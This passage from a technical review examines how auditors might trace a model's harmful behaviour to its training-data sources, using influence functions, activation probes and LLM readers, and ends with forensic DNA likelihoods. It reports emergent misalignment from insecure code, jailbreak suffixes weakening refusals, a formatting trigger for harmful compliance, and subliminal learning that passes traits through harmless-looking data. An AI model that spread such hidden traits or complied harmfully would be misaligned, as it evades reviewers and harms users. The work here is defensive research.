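A more accurate method, the one-step Newton approximation, recalculates the curvature without the source. In this example the remaining curvature is $1 - s$, and dividing the estimate by it gives the exact answer. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, show that the approximation is exact whenever the loss is quadratic, as it is here. They consider it computationally demanding because every group needs its own inverse Hessian, but that is less of an obstacle for an auditor with only four datasets to check.

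The example also shows why summed scores can't divide up the total change in a behaviour. At an exact minimum, the gradients of all the training examples add up to zero, so the estimates for all the sources must too. Even if all four datasets in the opening example had contributed to the 18-point rise in harmful compliance, their estimates could not all have the same sign. The estimates compare each source with the rest of the current mixture and contain no information about the model before fine-tuning. Shapley values, by contrast, would add up to the full 18 points.

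### What the sum leaves out

Adding up individual effects also ignores interactions between examples. If a dataset contains many near-copies of the same harmful answer, removing one may change almost nothing, even though removing all of them changes a lot. *Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis* (2022) gives a formula in which a group's effect equals the sum of the individual effects minus a term for every combination of two or more of its examples. In some cases, the group's effect is exponentially larger than the sum.

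Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, add a correction for pairs of examples. If $u_S$ is the sum of $H^{-1}\nabla L(z, \theta^*)$ over the examples in group $S$, their estimate of the change after removing the group is

$$\frac{1}{n}\nabla\phi(\theta^*)^\top u_S + \frac{1}{2n^2}\, u_S^\top H_\phi\, u_S.$$

The first term is the ordinary summed influence. The second term, where $H_\phi$ is the curvature of the behaviour itself, is large when the examples in the group push the model in similar directions.

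They tested the correction on six combinations of dataset and small model, using groups of similar examples and retraining without each group. The corrected estimates matched the true order of the effects best in all six, improving the rank correlation by up to 0.67. (A rank correlation is 1 when two lists are in the same order and about 0 when their orders are unrelated.)

However, the correction accounts only for curvature in how the behaviour responds to the weights. It still uses the ordinary estimate of how far the weights move. In the example of the mean, the behaviour is the model's single weight, so $H_\phi$ is zero and the corrected estimate for a source with half the data is still half the true effect.

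Heo and colleagues also used the scores to choose fine-tuning data for Llama-3.1-8B, picking 5% of a pool of about 270,000 examples for each of seven tasks. Models trained on the examples with the highest ordinary scores averaged 57.3% across the tasks, compared with 63.0% for random selection and 66.9% for selection with the correction. On grade-school mathematics, models scored 19% with ordinary scores and 47% with random selection. The researchers attribute such failures to redundancy, since the highest-scoring examples tend to resemble one another. This experiment tested adding data, but the same redundancy affects the total for a source.

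### Making the calculation feasible

The full Hessian is far too large to compute for a language model. For a model with a billion weights, it has $10^{18}$ entries. Researchers have dealt with this in several ways, and some have also tried to account for how the model was actually trained.

**EK-FAC** approximates each layer's curvature separately, using two much smaller matrices, one calculated from the layer's inputs and the other from the gradients at its outputs. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has about 17 million weights, so its exact Hessian would have about 280 trillion entries, while the two smaller matrices have about 17 million each. An older method, K-FAC, uses the same two matrices. EK-FAC adds another pass through the data to correct the estimated strength of the curvature in each direction. In 2023, researchers at Anthropic used EK-FAC to apply influence functions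 to models with up to 50 billion parameters.

**TRAK**, also from 2023, compresses each gradient by multiplying it by a random matrix. This reduces millions or billions of numbers to a much shorter list while roughly preserving the dot products between gradients, and it makes the curvature matrix small enough to invert. TRAK also treats the model as approximately linear around its trained weights.

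**SOURCE** (2024) accounts for the course of training by dividing the run into a few segments and treating the gradients and curvature as constant within each one. It can therefore represent a model that never reached a minimum, but it needs checkpoints saved during training.

**MAGIC** (2025) differentiates through the entire training run. The auditor repeats the training while saving enough information to reconstruct every step, then works backwards from the final behaviour to calculate how it depends on the weight given to each example in training. The method doesn't need to approximate the curvature of the loss or assume that training reached a minimum.

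Quirke and colleagues compared several of these methods by fine-tuning GPT-2 on Wikipedia text. They retrained the model 400 times on different subsets of the data and checked how well the summed scores predicted the loss on 50 test passages.

| Method | Rank correlation with retraining |
|---|---|
| MAGIC | 0.98 |
| SOURCE | 0.39 |
| EK-FAC | 0.26 |
| TrackStar, which also uses random projection | 0.18 |

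MAGIC's predictions were nearly perfect, while the other methods' were weak. But the test used summed scores to predict the effects of subsets of one fairly uniform dataset, and the effects of separately compiled sources may be harder to predict. MAGIC also calculates only the slope at the current mixture. For a model that had converged to the mean of its data, it would give $s(1-s)(b-a)$, the same underestimate as before.

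MAGIC scores every training example for one behaviour in a single calculation, but it requires the original data, starting model and training recipe, and at least as much computation as a full training run. An auditor who has all that could instead retrain the model four times, leaving out a different one of the company's four datasets each time. Those runs would measure the true effects, for as many behaviours as the auditor wanted to test. MAGIC makes more sense when there are hundreds of sources, or when the auditor doesn't know in advance how to divide up the data.

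Methods that use only the finished model need less computation and can handle much larger models. In *dattri-LLM*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report running several of them on models with up to 110 billion parameters using four processors, although they scored only 512 training sequences in each speed test.

### Tests on single examples

Sindlinger and colleagues tested whether influence functions can find the training sentences that taught a model a particular grammatical construction or fact. They trained GPT-2-style models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, then trained others without any sentences that contained the construction or supported the fact. For the main test, they kept only questions that the model trained on all the data got right and the model trained without those sentences got wrong, which indicates that the removed sentences were responsible for the correct answers.

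They then scored individual sentences by their influence on the correct answer minus their influence on an incorrect one. The table shows how many of the ten highest-scoring sentences contained the construction or fact, with the best method in each case.

| What the model had learned | Share of the top ten sentences |
|---|---|
| "There are few cars", not "There are all cars" | Up to 86% |
| Word order in questions such as "Which girls ran?" | Up to 51% |
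| "I'm not playing anymore", not "I'm playing anymore" | Up to 51% |
| "The boy hurt himself", not "The boy hurt herself" | 30% |
| Facts, from general text | 35% |
| Facts, from Wikipedia | 26% |

Some of the other high-scoring sentences were still relevant. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn to use "himself". For facts learned from Wikipedia, 66% of the top ten sentences found with K-FAC mentioned only one of the two things the fact connects, such as Paris without France. But BM25, a standard keyword search, found the right sentences every time for "himself" and "herself", so influence functions don't always improve on much simpler methods.

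These results are about ranking sentences, and the scores could not be added up to estimate a source's effect. The researchers rescaled every gradient to the same length to keep a few unusually large ones from dominating. Rescaling improves searches for relevant sentences but discards information about the size of each sentence's effect.

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, directly tested methods that estimate an example's effect by following the training run. They removed one example from a single training step, repeated the remaining steps exactly as before, and compared the actual change in the model's loss with the methods' predictions.

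The choice of formula was one major source of error. Existing methods assumed stochastic gradient descent, which moves the weights by a fixed multiple of the gradient. Most developers use AdamW, which also carries over part of earlier updates and adjusts the step size separately for each weight. Deng and colleagues derived a formula for AdamW, and the table compares the rank correlations of the new and older formulas.

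| Model | Learning rate | AdamW formula | Older formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small image classifier (CNN) | 0.001 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Small image classifier (CNN) | 0.00001 | 0.79 | 0.53 |
| GPT-2 | 0.0001 | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| GPT-2 | 0.00001 | 0.84 | 0.48 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 0.000006 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 0.0000005 | 0.67 | 0.33 |

The AdamW formula was better in every case, but its predictions were still poor when the learning rate was high. A higher learning rate means larger training steps, which make a straight-line approximation less accurate. The errors also build up over the rest of the run, so predictions were better for examples near the end of training. If a developer trains on one dataset early and another late, the auditor's estimate for the early one is likely to be less reliable.

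### Can gradients connect insecure code to harmful answers?

The most relevant test for a safety audit involves *emergent misalignment*, in which fine-tuning a model on bad data from one narrow domain makes it behave badly well outside that domain. Earlier researchers found that models trained to write insecure code also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) tested whether gradients could link those answers to the insecure code in *Follow the Gradient*.

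One study used a Qwen model and a Mistral model that other researchers had fine-tuned on insecure code. It measured how closely the gradients of each model's harmful answers matched the gradients of 6,000 insecure code examples and 6,000 similar but secure ones. The calculation left out the Hessian and used only the last four blocks of the model, so the scores measure similarity and don't estimate the size of an effect.

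The metric is *AUC*, the probability that a randomly chosen insecure example scores higher than a randomly chosen secure one. Chance would produce an AUC of 0.5.

| Model used to calculate the gradients | Before fine-tuning on insecure code | After | After, using the other model's harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.552 | 0.604 | 0.247 |
| Mistral | 0.431 | 0.865 | 0.832 |

The link was strong for Mistral and weak for Qwen. When the researchers used Qwen to analyse Mistral's harmful answers, the order largely reversed, with secure examples usually scoring higher. An auditor who has to use a substitute for the model under investigation could therefore be seriously misled.

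Even the Mistral result does not show that the scores identify the cause. The models had been trained on the insecure examples but not on the secure ones, so the scores may partly reflect which examples each model had seen. The comparison with the models before fine-tuning can't rule this out, because those models had seen neither set. In a real audit, the model has been trained on every dataset in the mixture, so a stricter test would train a model on both sets of code and then check whether the insecure examples still scored higher.

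The AUC of 0.865 measures how often the scores rank a pair of examples correctly, not the probability that the insecure code was responsible. The evidence that the insecure code was the cause comes from the earlier training experiments, in which models trained on secure code did not become broadly misaligned.

### Tests on groups and whole sources

Koh and colleagues tested influence functions on whole sources in 2019, using logistic regression, a much simpler kind of model. Crowdworkers had written the examples in one dataset, so each worker counted as a source. The summed influence scores of each worker's examples had a rank correlation of 0.77 to 0.86 with the actual effects of removing those examples. The number of examples a worker had written did not predict that worker's influence.

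Koh and colleagues also constructed 1,700 groups in each of five other datasets, with each group containing between 0.25% and 25% of the data. The rank correlations were between 0.89 and 0.99, although the estimates were usually too small. So influence functions may rank sources correctly while misjudging how much each one matters. But the researchers constructed artificial cases in which the estimate had the wrong sign, and they left open whether their results would hold for neural networks.

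Experiments on language models have mostly tested groups of training examples selected by influence score. Dai and colleagues studied 15 grammatical rules using models with about 67 million parameters. For each rule, they set aside the sentences that directly illustrated it, then removed the 60,000 most influential of the remaining sentences, about 2.5% of the data. Retraining without those sentences lowered accuracy on the rule by a median of 12 percentage points more than removing a similar random group did. Removing the sentences selected for one rule lowered accuracy on that rule by a median of 11.4 points, but on other rules by only 0.3 points.

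Reddy and colleagues ran a similar test on safety. They scored all 939,343 examples in the Tulu 3 fine-tuning dataset by similarity to a collection of unsafe answers and removed the top 20%. They trained three models on the rest and attacked them with harmful requests followed by strings of characters chosen to weaken refusals.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded after training on all of Tulu 3 | After removing 20% by gradient similarity | After removing 20% chosen by a language model |
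|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7% | 37% | 47.3% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38% | 30% | 39% |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48% | 41% | 46% |

Removing the data that gradient scores identified made the models safer, while removing the data that a language model flagged as unsafe mostly did not. This is stronger evidence than the AUC because it comes from retraining. It also suggests that gradient scores can find harmful data that looks innocent, as the auditor in the opening example would need to do. But removing more data didn't always make the models safer. For the Llama model, 39% of attacks still succeeded after 40% of the data was removed, about the same as when nothing was removed.

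These experiments show that removing high-scoring examples can change a behaviour, but an auditor needs to know whether an existing dataset's total score predicts the effect of removing it. Reddy and colleagues removed examples from many parts of Tulu 3, including 7.9% of one mathematics collection and 19.4% of another. They did not retrain with either collection entirely removed, so these percentages don't show which collection did more to weaken safety.

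Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, reverse the usual calculation. They adjust one copy of the model to make one of the model's own outputs more likely and another copy to make the same output less likely, then look for the training passages whose loss differs most between the two copies. Averaging these differences over a dataset would be an easy way to score it. However, their retraining check covered only four outputs from a small model and removed at most 0.6% of the data.

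### An estimated effect is not a probability of responsibility

Unlike most DNA likelihood ratios, an influence score concerns what a dataset did and not just whether it was present. But the score doesn't come with the probabilities needed to treat it as evidence in the forensic sense. Suppose the calculation predicts that removing a dataset would lower harmful compliance by 3 percentage points. The auditor would still need to know how often a dataset that raised compliance gets a score like that, and how often a harmless dataset does. Scores also vary with the seed, so a harmless dataset could receive a score of 3 points by chance.

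An influence function also extrapolates linearly from the one mixture the developer used. An auditor can therefore use the scores to decide which sources to investigate first, but should retrain without the highest-scoring ones before attributing the behaviour to any of them.

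## Can a model's activations, or a reader of the data, identify the responsible source?

Auditors can use two methods that take less compute than influence functions. They can compare the model's activations on the training data with its activations when it produces the behaviour, or have a language model read each training example and score how strongly the example seems to encourage the behaviour.

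### Matching activations

Activations are the numbers that each layer of a model produces as it processes text. Averaging them over an answer gives a single vector. If one answer complies with a request and another refuses it, subtracting the refusal's vector from the compliant answer's vector gives a direction that partly represents compliance.

Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) uses such directions to investigate a fault in OLMo 2 7B, an earlier model from the Allen Institute. (Goodfire is a company that studies the internals of AI models.) Before preference tuning, the model refused to write a message spreading false information about a competitor. Afterwards it still refused the plain request, but complied in 95% of attempts when the request ended with a limit of 50 words. Other harmless formatting instructions could also trigger compliance with harmful requests. Xiao and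 Aranguri searched for the cause in four steps:

1. Collect 150 harmful requests with formatting instructions that the model refused before preference tuning but sometimes answered afterwards.
2. Run both answers to each request through the earlier model. Subtract the activations for the refusal from those for the harmful answer, and average the differences to get a behaviour vector, $b$.
3. For each preference pair in the training data, subtract the activations for the rejected answer from those for the preferred one to get a vector, $d$.
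4. Rank the pairs by cosine similarity:

$$\cos(b, d) = \frac{b \cdot d}{\|b\|\,\|d\|}$$

The result is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. Xiao and Aranguri call $b$ a probe, although they obtain it by averaging, not by training a classifier. When they added $b$ to the earlier model's activations, the model complied with more harmful requests, but only those with a formatting instruction. The vector therefore captured this particular fault and not just a general willingness to comply.

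The researchers then repeated the preference tuning with changes to the 378,000 training pairs. Removing the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs reduced the rate of harmful answers by 63%. Swapping the preferred and rejected answers in those pairs instead reduced it by 78%, but slightly worsened the model's performance in mathematics. At this scale the method did better than a language-model reader and a gradient-based method, although both did better than it when the researchers removed the fewest pairs. Once they had the vector, ranking the whole dataset cost about $30, compared with $320 for gradients and $500 for the reader.

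They come closest to attributing the fault to a source when they group the answers by which of 20 language models wrote them. They calculated what percentage of each model's preferred answers appeared in the 3,000 highest-ranked pairs, then removed every pair containing an answer from any of the four models with the highest percentages. The four ranking methods they tried each picked a different group of four models, and removing the best group reduced harmful answers by 84%. If all 20 models had supplied equal numbers of answers, removing four would delete about 37% of the pairs, compared with 8% when filtering 30,000 pairs. The result shows that removing those models' answers helps, but it doesn't establish that those four were the main cause.

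GPT-4o graded the answers, and the highest-graded answer to each prompt became the preferred one. This grading may also be part of the cause, since swapping the labels worked better than deleting the pairs. Ranking the models that wrote the answers would not reveal a grading problem.

### Why the top-ranked example is not an explanation

Every ranking has a highest-scoring example, even if no example had much effect. In the OLMo 2 data, the highest-ranked pairs favour answering crude or harmful requests, while the lowest-ranked pairs favour refusing similar ones. An auditor who read only the top of the list would find a convincing explanation for why the model learned to comply. But if the model had learned to refuse more often, the bottom of the list would have explained that just as convincingly.

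Averaging over a whole dataset includes its lowest-ranked examples as well as its highest-ranked ones. If 1,000 pairs have a similarity of 0.5 to compliance and 2,000 have a similarity of −0.4, the average is −0.1, so the dataset leans towards refusal even though its top-ranked examples lean towards compliance.

Even the average can mislead, because it compares two written answers with each other and not with what the model would have said. Suppose an auditor rates harmfulness from 0 to 10, and the preferred answer scores 6, the rejected answer 9, and the model's usual answer 1. The difference between the written answers points towards safety, but training on the pair could still make the model more harmful by pulling it towards the preferred answer. Some directions also have a component that most datasets share, so comparing several datasets is safer than interpreting a single average.

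### Are these scores a form of influence function?

Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, argue that simple activation scores approximate influence functions. They start by replacing the usual measure of behaviour with a concept's activation, $\phi = v \cdot a(x_{\text{test}})$, where $v$ is a direction that represents the concept and $a(x_{\text{test}})$ is the model's activation vector on a test prompt. Putting this $\phi$ into the usual influence formula, and ignoring the sign and constant factor, gives Concept Influence, $\nabla \phi^\top H^{-1} \nabla L(z, \theta)$. To avoid calculating gradients and curvature, the researchers simplify it as follows:

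1. Replace the Hessian $H$ with the identity matrix, as if the curvature were the same in every direction. The score becomes $v^\top M g$, where $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations on the training example. The matrix $M$ describes how a weight change prompted by the training example would alter activations on the test prompt.
2. Replace $M$ with the identity matrix as well, which leaves $v \cdot g$.
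3. Replace $g$ with the difference between the activations for the training answer, $y$, and for the model's own answer, $y'$. The score is now $v \cdot [a(x, y) - a(x, y')]$, which Kowal and colleagues call the projection difference.
4. To save more time, leave out the model's own answer. The result, $v \cdot a(x, y)$, is the vector filter.

The derivation explains why activation scores might work, but its second step discards information that an auditor often needs, because $M$ connects training on one kind of prompt to behaviour on another, such as training on insecure code to harmful answers about other subjects. Kowal and colleagues found that scores from methods that use $v$ agreed more closely with one another than with ordinary influence scores, and concluded that gradients and activations measure fundamentally different kinds of influence.

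The tests used four fine-tuning datasets. Half of each was harmless, and the other half contained either extreme opinions, dangerous medical advice, insecure code or incorrect mathematics. Full Concept Influence gave the best results when the highest-scoring examples were removed and the model was retrained. The simpler scores were competitive for opinions and medical advice, but the vector filter sometimes failed completely to identify the incorrect mathematics examples. The vector filter took 57 seconds to score 1,000 examples, while influence functions took 1,161 seconds, not counting the time to calculate the curvature.

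The vector filter did well on OpenAssistant, a public collection of conversations written by people. Fine-tuning on all the data raised a model's "evil" score from about 0.5 to 2.3 on a scale of 0 to 100. Training on only the 5% of examples that the filter rated safest gave a score of 0.8, and the model followed instructions equally well. The filter is useful for choosing data, but the behaviour was so rare that the test provides limited evidence about whether the filter can find its cause.

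### A test with a known answer

Rosser and Lee compared activation methods with a language-model reader by fine-tuning a model on 6,000 examples of risky financial advice and 6,000 harmless conversations. The financial advice caused emergent misalignment, while the conversations alone did not. The researchers used four methods to score all 12,000 examples:

- **EK-FAC**, the influence-function method with approximate curvature.
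- **Activations**, which measured how fine-tuning had changed the model's activations on each training example. An example scored highly if its activations had moved in the same direction as those on prompts that elicited the behaviour.
- **A probe**, a classifier trained to separate the activations of invented answers that strongly showed the behaviour from those of invented answers that strongly showed its opposite. The score was the projection of an example's average activations onto the classifier's direction.
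- **A reader**, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, which rated each example from −5 to 5. Its instructions were to ignore the topic and look for patterns that might indirectly encourage the behaviour.

For each method, the researchers removed the 6,000 highest-scoring examples, retrained the model and measured how often it gave misaligned answers to eight questions, each asked 100 times.

| Examples removed | Finance examples found | Misaligned answers after retraining |
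|---|---|---|
| None | | 18.7% |
| 6,000 at random | 50.3% | 13.9% |
| 6,000 chosen by EK-FAC | 70.8% | 12.2% |
| 6,000 chosen by activations | 67.6% | 6.1% |
| 6,000 chosen by the probe | 76.4% | 2.7% |
| 6,000 chosen by the reader | 97.3% | 0% |
| All 6,000 finance examples | 100% | 0% |

The reader separated the sources almost perfectly, and the probe removed most of the misalignment despite missing nearly a quarter of the finance examples. EK-FAC found slightly more finance examples than the activation method, but its model gave twice as many misaligned answers, possibly because some finance examples have much more effect than others. Finding examples from the harmful source is therefore not quite the same task as finding the examples that cause the harm.

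This was an easy case. The harmful source made up half the data and consisted of recognisably bad advice, so the reader could identify it without knowing how the model learned. The researchers also knew how many examples to remove and that removing them would eliminate the behaviour. When they applied the same methods to broader habits of an Olmo 3 model, removing the top-ranked examples mostly worked no better than random removal.

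An auditor who knows which source each example came from can compare whole sources, which is easier than separating individual examples. EK-FAC placed about 71% of the finance examples in the top half of its ranking but only 29% of the harmless ones, so even this weak filter clearly ranked the finance source higher. But a method that responds to topic or writing style could produce a similar gap between two harmless datasets, so a large gap alone does not show that the higher-scoring source caused the behaviour.

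### Predicting what a dataset will teach

A stricter test is to predict a behavioural change before training. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla et al.) does this with a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that breaks a model's activations into many features, which often correspond to recognisable concepts such as refusals or bold text.

They grouped related features and measured how much more often each group appeared in Dolci's preferred answers than in its rejected ones. They used these differences to predict how preference tuning would change Llama-3.1-8B's answers. Across the feature groups, the predictions explained 90% of the variation in the actual changes. Predictions about changes on particular kinds of prompt were less accurate, explaining 58%, partly because many of those kinds made up only about 0.1% of the data. The test prompts also came from Dolci, so these figures don't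 show how well the method predicts behaviour in unfamiliar situations.

The method also identifies the training examples behind each prediction. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* (2026) describes a group of examples that encouraged the model to praise people for nonsensical ideas about physics. General sycophancy tests showed little change after training, so an auditor relying on them would have missed the problem. An auditor could list the suspected sources of a predicted behaviour by counting how many examples in such a group came from each dataset.

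The researchers tested the method on a known cause by rewriting answers to 5% of the prompts in both the supervised and preference data to mention goblins. The trained model mentioned goblins in about half its answers on one set of tests, and the method identified the cause. But finding relevant examples doesn't guarantee a fix. Bhalla and colleagues tried to prevent four behaviours that appeared only on particular kinds of prompt. Their best interventions reduced all four on average, but only the reduction in invented web links was statistically reliable.

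In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) tested whether activations could predict the effects of many separate datasets. They took 66 values from Anthropic's constitution, a document that describes how Claude should behave, and fine-tuned four base models on datasets that each promoted one value. They scored how much training on one value changed a model's support for each of the others. If a model had favoured a value in 60% of test situations and training on another value raised this to 80%, the score was 0.5, because training had closed half the gap to 100%.

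The researchers also made an activation vector for each value from generic examples of answers that supported or opposed it. Training on one value could change the model's support for another, and this effect had a rank correlation of 0.45 with the similarity between the two values' vectors, but only 0.05 with the similarity between their written descriptions. An auditor who judged datasets by their descriptions would therefore have done little better than guessing.

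A correlation of 0.45 leaves most of the order unexplained. Some of the error is unavoidable because similarity is the same in both directions, while training effects often differ by direction, as in Siboni and Rostami's experiment. Liu and colleagues estimate that this limits any symmetric measure to a correlation of about 0.89. The correlation for activations is well below that limit, even though each training set promoted a single value, which made its purpose clearer than that of most datasets in a real mixture.

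### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A language-model reader can only find a harmful dataset if something in the text reveals the harm. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) showed that a dataset can pass on a trait that nothing in its text reveals. They instructed a teacher model to prefer owls, had it generate sequences of numbers, and removed any output that wasn't correctly formatted. They then fine-tuned a student model, a copy of the original, on the remaining sequences. The student named owls as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. The researchers call this *subliminal learning*.

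Harmful tendencies can spread in the same way. Cloud and colleagues made GPT-4.1 misaligned by training it on insecure code, then had it write step-by-step solutions to school mathematics problems. They removed solutions that were wrong or showed signs of misalignment. A student trained on the rest gave misaligned answers to about 8% of neutral questions, compared with less than 1% for students trained on solutions from aligned teachers. If a similar model had written the mathematics dataset in the opening example, a reader would probably find only correct solutions and rule it out as the source.

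Having the same model read the data might not help. When Cloud and colleagues put the teachers' number sequences in a model's prompt instead of training on them, its preferences didn't change. Subliminal learning also mostly fails when the teacher and student come from different base models, which suggests that the signal depends on details of the model rather than a hidden meaning in the numbers.

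In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found that instructing the teacher to prefer an animal shifted its activations in a particular direction, and that training on the teacher's data shifted the student's activations in a similar direction. When they removed this direction from the teacher as it generated the data, students acquired almost none of the preference. An auditor with the right model could therefore detect a trait that no reader of the data would see, but would need to know which trait to look for.

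The teacher's trait can also be hard to guess from the student's behaviour. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that a teacher instructed to prefer emerald can increase a student's preference for green more than for emerald.

Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, describe a way to find an unknown trait when one teacher has written several datasets. They fine-tune the same base model separately on each dataset and compare the changes in its weights. Abilities needed for different tasks should vary from one dataset to another, while the teacher's trait should appear about equally in all of them. If $\bar\Delta$ is the average weight change and $S$ is the covariance matrix of the changes across datasets, their estimate of the trait's direction is proportional to

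$$S^{-1}\bar\Delta.$$

Suppose three datasets change a capability by 2, 6 and 10 units and the trait by 1.1, 0.8 and 1.1. The average change is 6 for the capability and 1 for the trait, so it mostly reflects the capability. The two sets of changes are uncorrelated, and their variances are about 10.7 and 0.02. Dividing each average by its variance gives about 0.6 for the capability and 50 for the trait, so the estimate points almost entirely to the trait.

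Egan and colleagues recovered animal preferences this way and could make them obvious by amplifying the direction in the model's weights. The method always produces a direction, even when there is no hidden trait, so the auditor has to check what the direction does. The auditor also can't use it to identify the responsible dataset, because it works only if all the datasets carry the trait, but can use it to find a problem with the teacher that wrote them.

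Gradient methods have had mixed success in finding the responsible data within a single dataset. In *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026) ranked number sequences by their estimated contribution to an animal preference and trained separate students on the highest- and lowest-ranked tenths. For one Qwen model taught to prefer dogs, EK-FAC clearly separated influential sequences from the rest. With Olmo 3 7B, scores for whole sequences were nearly useless for two of the three animals. Scoring individual tokens worked better, probably because only a few tokens in each sequence carry the signal.

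It is uncertain how often subliminal learning occurs in ordinary training. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that it depended on LoRA, a common method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt. One student model mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers about favourite animals when the system prompt matched the one used in training, but in only 13% without a system prompt, close to the 9% before training. Blank and colleagues likewise found subliminal learning only with LoRA. Cloud and colleagues' strongest results came from OpenAI's fine-tuning service, whose training method is not public.

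An auditor shouldn't clear a model-written dataset just because its text looks harmless. Cloud and colleagues suggest that safety evaluations may need to track where training data comes from. For each such dataset, the auditor should find out which model wrote it, whether that model had any known faults, and whether it shares a base model with the model being investigated.

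## What if the responsible source is small or its effect is faint?

Training runs with different seeds produce slightly different models. This variation can hide a dataset's small effect, or make a dataset with no effect seem to have one. Forensic scientists have a similar problem with stains that contain only a few cells, where chance determines which of a person's alleles the DNA test detects.

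### Chance in faint DNA samples

The term *low-template sample* has no exact definition, but *Forensic trace DNA* (van Oorschot, Ballantyne and Mitchell, 2010) gives 100 picograms (trillionths of a gram) as a common limit, which is the DNA in about 17 cells. Laboratories can lose up to 75% of the DNA while extracting it, and they often amplify only part of the extract.

Each cell has one copy of each of a person's two alleles at a location. If the amplification tube receives 20 copies of an allele on average, it will almost never receive none, but if the average is two, it will receive none about 14% of the time, and the allele will drop out of the profile. Peaks also become uneven when there are few copies. Amplification roughly doubles the DNA in each cycle, so if the reaction misses an allele's only copy in the first cycle, the final peak will be about half as tall as it should be.

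The main causes of drop-in are stutter and stray DNA from the crime scene or the laboratory. Stray DNA is no more common in faint samples, but it is more likely to show up. Some laboratories run 34 cycles of amplification instead of the usual 28. The extra cycles can produce up to 64 times as much DNA, but they also amplify any contamination.

### Allowing for a missing allele

Binary models exclude anyone with a missing allele, whereas other models calculate how probable the loss is. Suppose one person left a stain, the profile shows only allele 16 at one location, and the suspect is 16,18. If each allele has a 0.3 probability of dropping out and the probability of a drop-in is 0.05, the probability of this profile if the suspect left the stain is

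$$0.7 \times 0.3 \times 0.95 \approx 0.20.$$

The 16 appeared (0.7), the 18 dropped out (0.3) and no stray allele appeared (0.95).

For an unknown person, the calculation has to cover every possible genotype. *Lab Retriever* (Inman, Rudin and colleagues, 2015) describes a program that works out which drop-outs and drop-ins would turn each genotype into the observed profile. An allele is less likely to drop out completely if the person has two copies of it. The program sets that probability at half the square of the usual drop-out probability, which gives 0.045 here. The table uses a frequency of 0.1 for allele 16, as in the earlier example.

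| Unknown person's genotype | Proportion of people | Probability of seeing only a 16 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,16 | 0.01 | 0.907 | 0.0091 |
| 16 and another allele | 0.18 | 0.200 | 0.0359 |
| No 16 | 0.81 | 0.0005 at most | 0.0004 |

The products add up to about 0.045, so the likelihood ratio is 0.20 ÷ 0.045, or about 4.4. The profile is weak evidence that the suspect left the stain, even though one of the suspect's alleles is missing from it.

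This result depends heavily on the drop-out probability. If that were only 0.01, the ratio would be about 0.8, which slightly favours an unknown person. Inman and colleagues recommend estimating drop-out from peak heights, using samples with known amounts of drop-out as a guide, and repeating the calculation with several values. The drop-in probability usually matters less. Their default for it is 0.01 per location, which they consider high for a laboratory. Huffman and Ballantyne (2023), in *Validation of Probabilistic Genotyping Software for Single Cell STR Analysis*, measured 0.016 by running a very sensitive test on samples that contained no cells.

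### Thresholds and repeat tests

Many laboratories use two detection thresholds. They ignore peaks below about 50 units of fluorescence, which could be noise, and they treat a lone peak as two copies of one allele only if it is above about 150 to 200 units. An analyst would accept a lone peak of 120 units for allele 16 as real but could not conclude that the person had two copies of that allele.

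Thresholds waste information. A threshold of 200 units treats peaks of 199 and 201 differently, although they are almost identical evidence. Thresholds also fail to remove all drop-in. Huffman and Ballantyne used detection thresholds of 46 to 86 units, but their tallest drop-in peak was about 4,800 units.

In a review for NIST, Butler and colleagues warn that two tests of the same faint mixture can produce different profiles. Repeat tests help to separate real alleles from stray ones. Van Oorschot and colleagues cite evidence that the most accurate approach is to test a sample four times and report only the alleles that appear at least twice. If each test had a 30% chance of missing a real allele, that allele would pass this rule about 92% of the time. A particular stray allele that appeared in 0.5% of tests would pass about 0.015% of the time.

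But each test uses some of the DNA. Grisedale and van Daal (2012), in *Comparison of STR profiling from low template DNA extracts*, split faint samples into three parts, tested each and combined the results. This eliminated drop-in, but a single test on the whole sample was better by every other measure. The loss of information was especially clear with 25 picograms, the DNA in about four cells. In *Comment on Kokshoorn, B, and Blankers, BJ*, part of a later exchange with critics, they agreed that combining tests reduces drop-in but stressed how much information it loses.

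A likelihood calculation makes better use of repeat tests than a count of appearances. For each possible genotype, it multiplies together the probabilities of all the test results. Steele, Greenhalgh and Balding (2014), in *Verifying likelihoods for low template DNA profiles using multiple replicates*, tried this on up to eight tests of one person's DNA. The likelihood ratio cannot exceed 1 divided by the probability that an unrelated person has the same profile. With 500 picograms of DNA per test, one test reached that maximum. With 60 picograms, one test fell short by a factor of about 40, but two nearly reached it. With 15 picograms, one test fell short by a factor of about a million, and eight came within a factor of two.

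Repeat tests were less effective for mixtures. When one person left 30 picograms of DNA and another left 500, the ratio for the smaller contributor was still far below its maximum after eight tests, partly because it was still unclear which alleles belonged to whom.

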